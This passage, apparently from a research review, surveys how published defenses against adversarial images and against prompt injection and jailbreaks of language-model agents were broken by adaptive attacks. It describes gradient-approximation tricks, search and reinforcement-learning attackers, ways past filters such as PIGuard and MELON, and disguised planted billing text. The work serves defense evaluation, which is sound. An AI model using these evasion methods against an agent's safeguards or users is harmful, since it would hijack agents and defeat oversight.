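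### Detectors that caught only unaware attackers

By 2017 most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and researchers were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. They considered an attacker who was unaware of the detector, one who knew how it had been trained but not its parameters, and one who knew everything about it. Even against the unaware attacker, six of the ten did much worse than reported, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the detectors' inventors had. Against the attacker who knew everything, five gave no protection, three forced the attacker to alter the image slightly more, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

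One detector was a classifier retrained with an extra category for adversarial images. It caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits designed against the original classifier. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the retrained classifier, every attempt succeeded, and the changes to the images were only 10% larger on average.

Another detector relied on a real statistical difference that was an artifact of the dataset. Adversarial digits differed from natural ones in certain rarely used components of the image. This happened because the digits are centred, so the border pixels are nearly always zero, and standard attacks change them. The difference disappeared on colour photos, and an attacker could avoid it on digits by leaving the border unchanged.

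The detector that held up best ran the network 30 times, switching off a random selection of units each time, and rejected images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner first tried the approach that had beaten other detectors, and this one still caught 60% of the attacks. They then changed the attack's loss function to an average over many copies of the network, each with random units switched off, and 98% of attacks succeeded. The detector did make attacks harder, because the alteration on CIFAR-10 had to be about five times larger, but it was still invisible. Testing only the first tailored attack would have greatly overstated the protection the detector gave.

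### Obfuscated gradients

Inventors then began to report that their defenses survived gradient attacks with full access. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The nine were all the accepted defenses that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design makes the gradient useless to an attacker. Adversarial examples still exist within the limit, but the usual search can't find them. Under the conditions their inventors had set, six of the seven failed completely and one failed partly.

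| Type | Why the search fails | Remedy | Example, with robust accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step such as rounding has no usable gradient | Run the step normally, but compute the gradient as if it were a smooth step that does roughly the same thing | Thermometer encoding, which turns colour values into strings of ones and zeros: 50% to 0% |
| Stochastic gradients | The gradient differs on every run | Average it over many runs | Random resizing and padding: 32.8% to 0% |
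| Vanishing or exploding gradients | Long chains of computation shrink the gradient to nothing or blow it up | Search over a new variable whose images the defense leaves unchanged, or substitute a smooth stand-in | PixelDefend, which redraws the image with a generative model: 46% to 9% |

The remedy for shattered gradients is simpler than it may sound. Suppose a clean-up step g, such as JPEG compression, comes before a classifier f. The output of g looks much like its input, so the attacker pretends that g changes nothing when computing the gradient:

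∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. To attack a randomized defense, the attacker draws k versions of the network and averages their gradients. The inventors of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible".

Stochastic activation pruning is closer to today's hidden-state edits. In each layer it sets randomly chosen neurons to zero, with probabilities based on the size of their activations, and scales up the rest. Its inventors had tested it with an attack that took one step along one gradient. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step and corrected a numerical fault that made some of them explode. Robust accuracy fell to 9% at half the usual limit and 0% at the full limit. Because the defense is random, an attack could succeed once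 by luck, but accuracy was still below 10% when the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

They also listed five signs that a defense is obfuscating gradients:

1. An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
3. Attacks with no limit on the alteration still sometimes fail.
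4. Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.
5. Loosening the limit doesn't help the attacker.

One of these signs already appeared in the inventors' results for thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training, a defense explained below. Accuracy was 80% against their white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial examples made using a different model.

A defense can show none of the five signs and still fail, although many later papers treated their absence as proof that a defense was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a method that adds trained amounts of random noise inside the network. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection, a comparable network without the noise had a robust accuracy of 65.44%. Adding the noise appeared to raise this to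 70.26%, but accuracy was only 62.70% when the attacker averaged gradients over 25 draws of the noise, so the defense had made the network slightly less robust.

The signs appear when an attack is badly broken. Here the noise weakened the attack by a few percentage points, enough to create an apparent gain but not enough to make random search outperform gradients. An automated check in *Auto-ART* (2026) flags 11 of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients, which makes it useful for screening. But those 12 cases were already understood, and the worrying defenses are the ones whose masking nobody has found yet.

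### Defenses whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks

The criticism led more researchers to test their defenses with adaptive attacks. The share of defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had also provided detailed guidelines. To find out whether the better-tested defenses were any stronger, Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and got around all of them with existing techniques. The inventors acknowledged that the attacks worked in every case but one, in which nobody answered the first message.

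One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, obfuscates gradients on purpose. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) proposes that each layer keep only its k largest activations and set the others to zero. A tiny change in the image can change which activations are kept, so the output changes abruptly and an attacker can infer little about one point from the gradient at another nearby. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that the inventors presented the defense as causing almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images, and that their black-box test was weak and not adapted to the defense.

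The inventors claimed 13.1% robust accuracy for an ordinary network with k-winners-take-all and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues first ran the standard attack for 400 steps instead of 40, but the loss fluctuated without reliably improving. They then plotted the loss along a random direction and saw flat stretches with sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. A gradient computed on one flat stretch is useless beyond its edge, so they averaged the gradients at 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each image to smooth out the jumps. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training without k-winners-take-all is much more robust than that, so adding it made a working defense fail.

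Another of the thirteen defenses had been tested against an adaptive attack that missed its weakness. The defense was a detector that added random noise to an image and rejected the image if the classifier's scores shifted too much. Its inventors tested it against an attack that averaged over the noise, which is the right way to handle randomness, and reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks under one limit. But their attack still tried to make the classifier as wrong as possible, which produces abnormally confident mistakes that the detector could spot. Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed to reproduce the scores of an ordinary photo from another class. Their attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector never caught it. Conditional steering is open to the same kind of attack.

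Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy beat all thirteen defenses. Even a large suite of existing attacks can therefore miss the one that works.

### AmI and the choice of settings

AmI ("Attacks meet Interpretability") is the image defense most like today's attempts to steer a model through parts that researchers believe they understand. It protects face-recognition networks. Its inventors identified neurons associated with facial features such as eyes and noses, then built a second copy of the network that strengthens those neurons and weakens others. AmI rejects an image if the two networks disagree about whose face it shows. The inventors reported detection rates of around 90% or more for several attacks, and NeurIPS 2018 placed the paper in the top 3% of submissions.

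*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) describes a successful attack on AmI that took no account of how the defense worked. Carlini made images that the original network confidently misclassified, then checked whether AmI's second copy of the network made the same mistake. If it didn't, he tried again with another wrong label. Every attack eventually succeeded, with a median of 25 tries. AmI detected 0% of the attacks, while rejecting 9.9% of unaltered images. To know when to retry, an attacker needs some way to tell whether the defense accepted an image, but little else.

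Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, replied that the result depends on a setting, β, which controls how AmI strengthens the chosen neurons. In the code, a neuron's activation is multiplied by

2.15 − e^(−s/β)

where s is how far the activation lies above the minimum, in standard deviations. For a neuron with s = 5, the default β of 60 gives a factor of 1.23, and a β of 5 gives 1.78. Ma and colleagues generated 6,705 adversarial examples with Carlini's code. At the default they reproduced his detection rate of 0%. At β = 5, AmI caught all the examples that it had previously missed.

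This fairly corrects the claim that AmI is completely ineffective, but it doesn't show that the defense works. The examples had got past AmI at β = 60, so running them at β = 5 is a static test of a changed defense. Ma and colleagues did not attack the new setting or report its false-positive rate. Strengthening the neurons more would probably also make the two copies disagree more often about ordinary faces.

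More damaging for AmI, they couldn't reproduce its published detection rates at the default setting. For one attack that pastes a patch onto the face, they got 19%, while the published rate was 97%. They could match the published numbers only by choosing a different β for each attack, from 8 to 19. An operator can't do that without knowing which attack is coming. Activation steering has similar settings, its layer and strength, and a score obtained by tuning them on the attacks under test has the same problem.

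### Defenses that optimise while they run

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested defenses that do more computation at run time. For each image, most of them solve a small optimisation problem, either to clean the image or to adjust the network's activations. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit, except for the defense that adds offsets to activations, where the limit was a quarter as large.

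| What the defense does at run time | Earlier test | Re-test | Same model without it | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Adds offsets to activations | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Alters the image to unsettle wrong answers | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Makes the classifier surer of its first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
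| Cleans the image until altered views of it get the same label | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Cleans the image with one gradient step | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Cleans the image until a second network accepts it | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Cleans the image by comparing it with other images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

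Every figure fell, and four of the nine defenses left the model weaker than it had been without them. Croce and colleagues concluded that none significantly improved on static defenses, which run the same computation on every image. The method that adds and removes noise did provide some protection, since its underlying model had none. But its 33.7% is far below what adversarially trained models of moderate size achieve without its 176-fold slowdown.

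Of the methods in the record, the one that adds offsets to activations is the most similar to activation steering. It assumes that an attack pushes the activations further off course at each layer, so it compares them with a simplified reconstruction and computes offsets to correct them. Its inventors argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because it would have to drive the offsets to zero and because the gradient of the whole procedure was too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues pointed out that the defense could fail even with nonzero offsets. They let the defense compute its offsets, treated these as constants, and took the gradient of the final pass only. This rough approximation cut robust accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a better optimiser cut it to 5.6%. The inventors had reported 50% robust accuracy, but their trained models weren't public, so Croce and colleagues measured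 the 34.5% in their own re-creation of the original test.

Increasing the classifier's confidence in its first answer can't change that answer, but it does flatten the scores that many attacks follow. This defense failed even against an attacker who saw only the model's outputs. Croce and colleagues used an attack that relies only on the predicted label, with 10,000 queries per image, and accuracy exactly matched that of the model without the defense.

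Some of the inflated scores came from a default setting in AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks. When AutoAttack fails to fool a model, it returns the original image. Several inventors had run it on the underlying model and then tested the defended model on the results. Because the underlying models were already robust, most of those images were unaltered. The differential-equation method's accuracy was 60.9% on this mixture and 52.2% when Croce and colleagues transferred only altered images.

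The high failure rates are not just a result of re-attackers choosing weak targets or publishing only their successes. Athalye and colleagues took every qualifying paper from one conference, and Carlini and Wagner took the first papers to appear. Tramèr and colleagues selected their thirteen defenses before attacking them and reported all thirteen results. It is harder to draw conclusions about the many defenses that nobody has re-tested.

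### What survived, and where the field stands now

The main survivor in Athalye and colleagues' study was adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. It chooses the weights θ to solve

min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over δ within the limit of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Adversarial training uses a gradient attack on the network's current weights to alter images (the inner maximisation), then trains the network to label them correctly (the outer minimisation). On CIFAR-10, at the usual limit on how much an attack may change an image, the network still labelled 47% of attacked images correctly, and the researchers who re-attacked it couldn't disprove its inventors' claims. A variant that took some of its training examples from an earlier model and made the rest in single steps also performed as claimed, but the claims were modest. Its accuracy was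 about 16% at half the usual limit, where the main version keeps over 70%.

The effectiveness of adversarial training depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. The inventors of thermometer encoding trained against their own weaker attack and measured 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Training against small changes to every pixel also gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but says that it scales poorly with model size, does not transfer between types of attack, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

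Adversarial training, the best-attested defense in this record, changes the model's weights, so it is not an inference-time fix. It is also improving slowly. RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, lists 98 robust CIFAR-10 models for the usual perturbation limit, and *VanillaBench* (2026) dates them from 2018 to 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranked an adversarially trained model from that period first.

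Researchers continue to propose edits to activations. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds one to adversarially trained classifiers and reports a gain of 4.99 percentage points for one of them under a set of standard attacks, with some loss of ordinary accuracy. The improvement may be real, but several defenses that Croce and colleagues later broke had also scored well under standard attacks. Confirming it would require an attack built for this method.

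*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested old defenses, such as JPEG compression and added noise, as ways to clean the images that AI agents receive when they use web shops. When the attacker knew about the cleaning, robust accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% for JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% for added noise. The attack used techniques that Athalye and colleagues had published eight years earlier.

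AI agents can now do part of the work of re-attacking defenses. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a paper and its code and asked them to break the defense. A search for published defenses found 211 suitable papers with code, of which 46 could be made to run, yielding 51 implementations. The benchmark also includes 24 cleaned-up versions from a teaching course. In the conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the best agents together broke 87% of the teaching versions and 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4, then a leading model, broke 30% of the real ones on its own, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of these defenses already had published breaks, and success on the benchmark may not show that the original method fails. Still, the models date from mid-2025, and newer agents would probably do better. These results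 weaken the conclusion of Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks can't be automated. They also make it less plausible that a defense will stay safe because no expert is available to study it.

### How well the comparison with language models holds

For both image classifiers and language models, the inventor of a defense settles on a design first, and the attacker then studies it and needs to find only one way around it. Many inference-time fixes for language models have had only static tests by their own inventors, which is roughly where image defenses stood in 2017. A first round of adaptive testing by the same inventors will probably not be enough, because nearly all of the thirteen image defenses broken in 2020 had already been through one.

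Attackers have more freedom with text than they had with images, which makes language harder to defend in that respect. The image defenses failed even though the attacker could change each colour value by only a few steps. Someone writing an email or arguing with a chatbot can change every word, add pages of context, or start again with a different story. Small changes of wording are therefore a much weaker test of a fix than a real attack would be.

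Gradient attacks, however, work less well on text than on images. Pixel values can be adjusted slightly, but tokens are discrete, so the gradient may point to values that match no token, and the nearest real token may have a quite different effect. Access to the weights therefore helps an attacker less, and a failed gradient attack on a language model is weaker evidence of safety. The gap is narrowing. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent design new white-box attack algorithms for language models. These succeeded on up to 40% of requests about weapons of mass destruction against one open safety model, compared with at most 10% for existing algorithms.

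Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one, which makes sense when the attacker works in private on a copy of the model. An attacker without a copy has to send each attempt to a live service, where the operator may notice, so making the search longer can give some protection. How much depends on how closely the operator watches and whether the attacker can practise on a similar open model.

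Scoring is the hardest part of testing to carry over from image classifiers to chatbots. *Position* (2025), an essay on attacks against language models, argues that their problems are less clearly defined than those of image classifiers, and harder to solve and evaluate. A slightly altered photo of a dog still shows a dog, so anyone can count the classifier's errors. If a chatbot changes its answer after a user presses it to reconsider, someone has to decide whether it was manipulated or persuaded by a good argument. Counting every changed answer as a successful attack rewards the stubbornness that CoPE-Bench was built to catch, but a tester who excuses every change that follows a plausible argument will miss the attacks that work by sounding reasonable.

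## Adaptive attacks on defenses of language models

Prompt injection largely avoids this scoring problem, because a program can check whether an agent has sent the attacker's email. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues relied largely on such checks when they re-attacked 12 published defenses, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. The team included Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many of the image defenses, and researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The developers of most of the 12 defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

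### Four attackers and one loop

Every attack in the study repeats the same cycle of proposing texts, scoring them by the defended system's response and revising the best. Four kinds of attacker ran this cycle:

- Gradients. A program uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace. The researchers used this method against only one defense, because they consider it unreliable on text.
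- Reinforcement learning. A language model with no safety training writes an attack, sees the response and the score, and tries again, five times per session. After 32 sessions, training adjusts the attacking model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The researchers also gave this model the method section of each defense's paper.
- Search. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, rewrites earlier attempts. Another model grades the results from 1 to 10, and a program keeps a varied pool of the best ones. Each case allows up to 800 queries to the defended system.
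- People. More than 500 participants competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

The grades matter because an attacker who learns only whether an attack worked gets no guidance on how to improve until the first success. But a poor scoring rule can mislead the attacker. In one test, the goal was to make a model print a particular phrase. The reinforcement-learning attacker found that repeating the phrase many times earned a high score, but these attacks revealed little about the defense. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

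### Results for the 12 defenses

Nine of the 12 defenses are inference-time fixes. Spotlighting, sandwiching and RPO add text to the prompt. An optimiser tunes RPO's text in advance to make the model refuse harmful requests. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that check the model's input for attacks. DataSentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Several of these nine use a specially trained detector, but they don't change the protected model's weights. The other three (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign) retrain the protected model. None of the 12 edits hidden states, attention or decoding while the model runs.

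Retraining the model did not help. Attack success against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% with ready-made attacks to 96% with search, and attacks trained with reinforcement learning succeeded against Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case. Nasr and colleagues see the same mistake here as in early work on images. All three defenses train on attacks prepared in advance, unlike the adversarial training that held up on images.

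Search raised attack success against two prompt-level fixes, Spotlighting and sandwiching, from as low as 1% to above 95%. Against RPO, another prompt-level fix, reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases and gradient-based attacks in 96%. Search beat three of the four filters in at least 90% of cases, and the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. DataSentinel tests each input by asking a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and raises an alarm if the model doesn't repeat the key. The attacker found inputs that passed this test but still switched the model to a different task, which it did with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

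The study's most useful figures compare defended agents with an undefended one. The table below covers the defenses the researchers ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo, the simulated office. The attacks used 80 cases, and the query counts leave out those where search never succeeded.

| Defense | Ready-made attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Tasks completed when nobody attacks |
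|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Spotlighting made little difference on this model, even against the ready-made attack. Its 1% attack success rate comes from a test on Meta SecAlign's retrained model, where the same attack succeeded only 5% of the time without spotlighting. Most of the protection in that test therefore came from the model's training.

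The results on GPT-5 Mini were less one-sided. The ready-made attack never worked on it, with or without a defense. Search succeeded in 75% of cases against the undefended model, 69% with sandwiching, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues write that prompt-level defenses make a model no more robust. That fits their Gemini results, but a drop from 75% to 47% over 80 cases is too large to be explained by the choice of cases. The drop might still be due to chance in the search, because they ran it once per case and report that results vary a lot between runs. They expect a larger budget to raise the success rate on GPT-5 Mini too.

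### MELON and the value of knowing the defense

MELON lets researchers measure directly how much an attacker gains by knowing the defense. It runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the material. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, such as sending the same email, the call can't have come from the user's request, so MELON treats it as caused by planted text.

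The researchers first ran their search against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B without telling the attacker about the defense. The search succeeded in 76% of cases because some of the texts it tried happened to trigger the harmful call only in the normal run. The researchers then gave the attacking model full knowledge of MELON's paper and code. It soon found texts with instructions that applied only when the agent was doing the user's real task, so the second run did not trigger the harmful call. The success rate rose to 95%. If both tests used all 80 cases, failed attacks fell from about 19 to 4.

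Keeping the defense secret would have stopped roughly one attack in five on this model, and most attacks succeeded without knowledge of it. Once attackers know about the defense, an operator could change the harmless request in the second run, but text conditional on the user's real task would probably still get through.

The comparison covers one defense and one model, and knowing more about a defense does not always help an automated attacker. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their attacking model the reasons for each failure and PIGuard's internal scores, and its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker had concentrated on getting past the filter, and its texts became worse at getting the agent to act. A person could have ignored the extra information, so the result reflects how this attacker used the information more than its value. Against MELON, a single idea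 worked almost everywhere once the attacker had it, whereas PIGuard's scores only showed how close each text had come to passing the filter.

### People against search

People and the search attack both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defense. People collectively succeeded on all of them, and the search attack succeeded on 69%. The participants didn't know the models' real names or that a defense might be running, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. An attacker can learn a lot from these about why an attempt failed.

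The gap between the participants and search is partly due to the number of participants. A combination counted as broken if any participant broke it, while search ran only once on each. Only three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them broke 75%, slightly more than search, and the other two did worse. The result is therefore good evidence that search missed some breaks, but weak evidence that a typical skilled person beats a program.

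The competition also recorded how often individual submissions succeeded with and without each defense. MELON was tested on one task with six models, and the success rate fell on five of them, in the best case from 11.1% to 0.4%. At a constant success rate, that would raise the expected number of attempts needed for one success from about 9 to 250. With spotlighting, the rate rose on four of six models. This does not show that spotlighting helps attackers, because participants could earn more by shortening an attack that already worked, and many submissions may have been variations on earlier successes. The same bias may affect MELON's figures, though it is less likely to account for a 28-fold drop.

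### AutoDojo and attackers who see very little

The attacker in AutoDojo has much less information than the one in the 2025 study. It sees neither the agent's replies nor its tool calls, and it doesn't know which defense is running, if any. It learns only how many times a planted text succeeded, which a thief could find out by counting payments. Each text also has to work for several user requests, because someone who plants a fake hotel review can't choose who will read it.

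AutoDojo starts with known attacks and ranks them by their success against the live, defended agent. A language model uses the ranking to infer what kind of defense could explain it, then writes one new text. AutoDojo tries this text on the agent and adds it to the ranking. By default, it does this six times for each target. The final result must be a new text, even if one of the starting attacks did better, so AutoDojo sometimes scores below the ready-made attack on weak defenses.

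Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses on five models, using 389 cases from AgentDojo. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard stopped every ready-made attack but let through 28.0% of AutoDojo's. AutoDojo also raised the attack success rate from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, in which a trained model deletes suspicious instructions, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. These rates are much lower than those that search reached in the 2025 study, but the attacker here was far more constrained. On Claude Haiku 4.5, no more than 2% of attacks succeeded with or without a defense, so those results are little evidence of how well the defenses work.

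The texts that got past PIGuard often didn't look like instructions. In one case, a user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker had rewritten the planted text as ordinary billing details with a different account number. PIGuard passed the bill unchanged and the agent paid the attacker. Attacks got through much more often when the user left the details of the task open. AutoDojo got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the request named the action and all its details, compared with 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, though the latter rate comes from only 24 cases.

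AutoDojo also compares its attack with four earlier adaptive attacks, giving each the same number of trial runs against GPT-4o-mini. AutoDojo did best against all but two defenses, losing to an earlier attack on one and tying on the other. On DataFilter it reached 33.4% and the best earlier attack reached 5.7%, so a researcher who used only the earlier attacks would have underestimated the risk about sixfold. On PIGuard the figures were 28.0% and 18.1%.

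The comparison favors AutoDojo somewhat, because its starting texts include the output of two of its rivals. Two of the four also rely on reinforcement learning, which needs many more trials than the comparison allowed. When Ma and colleagues trained those two for as long as their inventors had, both improved, one substantially, but AutoDojo still did best against eight defenses.

### What later rounds do

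*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measures how success grows as an attacker keeps trying. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as screening invoices or drafting replies to support tickets. The attacker is a language model that has up to 15 rounds and remembers the earlier ones, while the defending model starts each round with no memory of them. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for a total of 945 contests.

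| Rounds allowed | Contests the attacker had won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 9.0% |
| 15 | 11.4% |

A test that stopped after one round would have put attack success between 0 and 1% for each defending model. After 15 rounds it was 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and still rising. (The conference abstract gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, 8.3 to 19.0%.)

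These gains could come from having more attempts, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same 15 attempts but no memory won none. This matters for risk estimates that extrapolate from the success rate of a single attempt, because they assume the attacker learns nothing between attempts.

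The benchmark mostly tests models without added defenses, but in one experiment the researchers added a paragraph to the prompt telling the model to trust the main part of its input over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, attack success fell from 40.7% to 25.9%, though the effect varied greatly between scenarios. In one, a rejected paper's author adds forged reviewer scores to a rebuttal, and the model deciding on acceptance has to ignore them. The forgery worked in 13 of 45 contests without the paragraph and in none with it. In another, the model has to keep a previous user's password secret, and the attacker won 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph.

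Zero in 45 is a good result against an attacker who learns from replies, but the attacker had not read the paragraph. One who had read it would try to make the false claim look like part of the main document. The paragraph might also make the model ignore genuine corrections, because they often come later and contradict earlier text. The researchers found no loss of ordinary helpfulness, but they checked only ten topics.

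### Newer re-attacks and the inventors' replies

Other researchers have since confirmed the direction of the 2025 results, usually with smaller effects. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, re-attacked seven of the same 12 defenses on two small open models. They averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each defense. On one model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On the other, it was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks. Their own defense, which retrains the model to check each action against the user's request, kept the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10%. They chose those attacks themselves, so their defense needs the same outside testing they gave the earlier ones.

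*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations of defenses against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets, over more than 20,000 attacks. All the defenses that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a check in ordinary program code held. It examined each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits secrets because the operator knows exactly which text must not get out. A check for bad recommendations or payments to the wrong account would be much harder to write.

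Some researchers helped break defenses they had developed or written about. Chawin Sitawarin, who ran the search attacks for Nasr and colleagues, had co-written StruQ. Sander Schulhoff, who helped run the human competition, had written the guide to sandwiching that the study cites. Two of PIGuard's inventors, Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao, later worked on AutoDojo, which confirmed that adaptive attacks get past PIGuard.

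Ma and colleagues object that the attackers in the 2025 study had full knowledge, large resources and human help, so its results show that a defense can fail in principle, not how well it would work in practice. They also say the human involvement makes the results impossible to reproduce. The first complaint is partly fair, because the search attack on the filters used their confidence scores, which an outsider might not see. But Nasr and colleagues describe the search as running without human guidance, and they needed gradients for only one attack on one defense. AutoDojo's own results also make the objection less important, since an attacker without any of these advantages still got past PIGuard in more than a quarter of cases.

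More researchers who propose defenses now consider adaptive attackers. *MINE* (2026) presents a filter that needs no training and removes passages it scores as suspicious. It was tested against an attacker who knew the method and all its settings, and who planted two passages on the document's topic at opposite ends of the text. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of questions and 23.20% on a version with longer documents. This is the right kind of attacker to test against, but it is only one attack design, and several image defenses withstood the first tailored attack and failed against the next.

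*RAISED* (2026) introduces a trained defense of the same name and reports an adaptive attack based on reinforcement learning. For most combinations of model and defense, the attack never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not claim this result as evidence of robustness, because a different attack might still succeed. Image researchers also had to learn that a failed attack does not prove robustness, after gradients gave their attacks no useful direction.

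### How much budget does an attacker need?

Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defense can be broken, not how much that costs. The successful attacks in the 2025 study were still cheap enough to answer the reasonable objection that nobody will spend a fortune to hijack one person's inbox. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median first success took between 14 and 46 queries, depending on the defense. AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard was already 26.0% after two rounds of rewriting and rose only to 30.8% after 12.

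The attacker's query budget matters much more against the strongest recent models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, sharing notes and a ranking of the best attempts. They switched off Google's external defenses, so the results describe the models alone. The planted texts asked for a harmless but unrelated action, to test whether a model obeys planted text separately from whether it recognises danger. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon attacked another copy of itself, the defender was still resisting in 87 of 100 scenarios after 150 queries, but in only 66 after the full budget of 320. Three weaker Gemini models, each attacking with 150 queries, didn't succeed in any scenario.

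Attackers can also reuse successful strategies, which spreads the effort of finding them over many targets. With Gemini 3.8 Flash defending and Gemini 4 Argon attacking, the defender resisted in 35 of 100 scenarios when the attackers began each one from scratch. When they could add each successful strategy to a shared collection and use it in later scenarios, the defender resisted in 5. The effort needed for a first successful attack may therefore be a poor guide to the effort needed for later ones.

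The stronger objection is that hundreds of strange emails to one company may attract attention, even if they cost little to send. An attacker could practise elsewhere, but this works poorly if the practice model is different from the target's. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that attacks built on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, and that even search run directly against GPT-5 succeeded only about 5% of the time. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of attacks, the sequences worked again in 67% of trials on the original model and 12% on the others. However, an attacker can often rent access to the same model the target uses and build a similar assistant to practise on. They can't easily copy the operator's own set-up, including any fix the operator has kept private.

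An operator can also make an attacker's search harder by letting the defending model remember earlier attempts. In tests by Jain and colleagues, this cut attack success from 57% to 31%. It only works if the attempts reach the same session, and attempts made through planted emails and web pages usually don't.

### Rates that don't compare, and filters that still help

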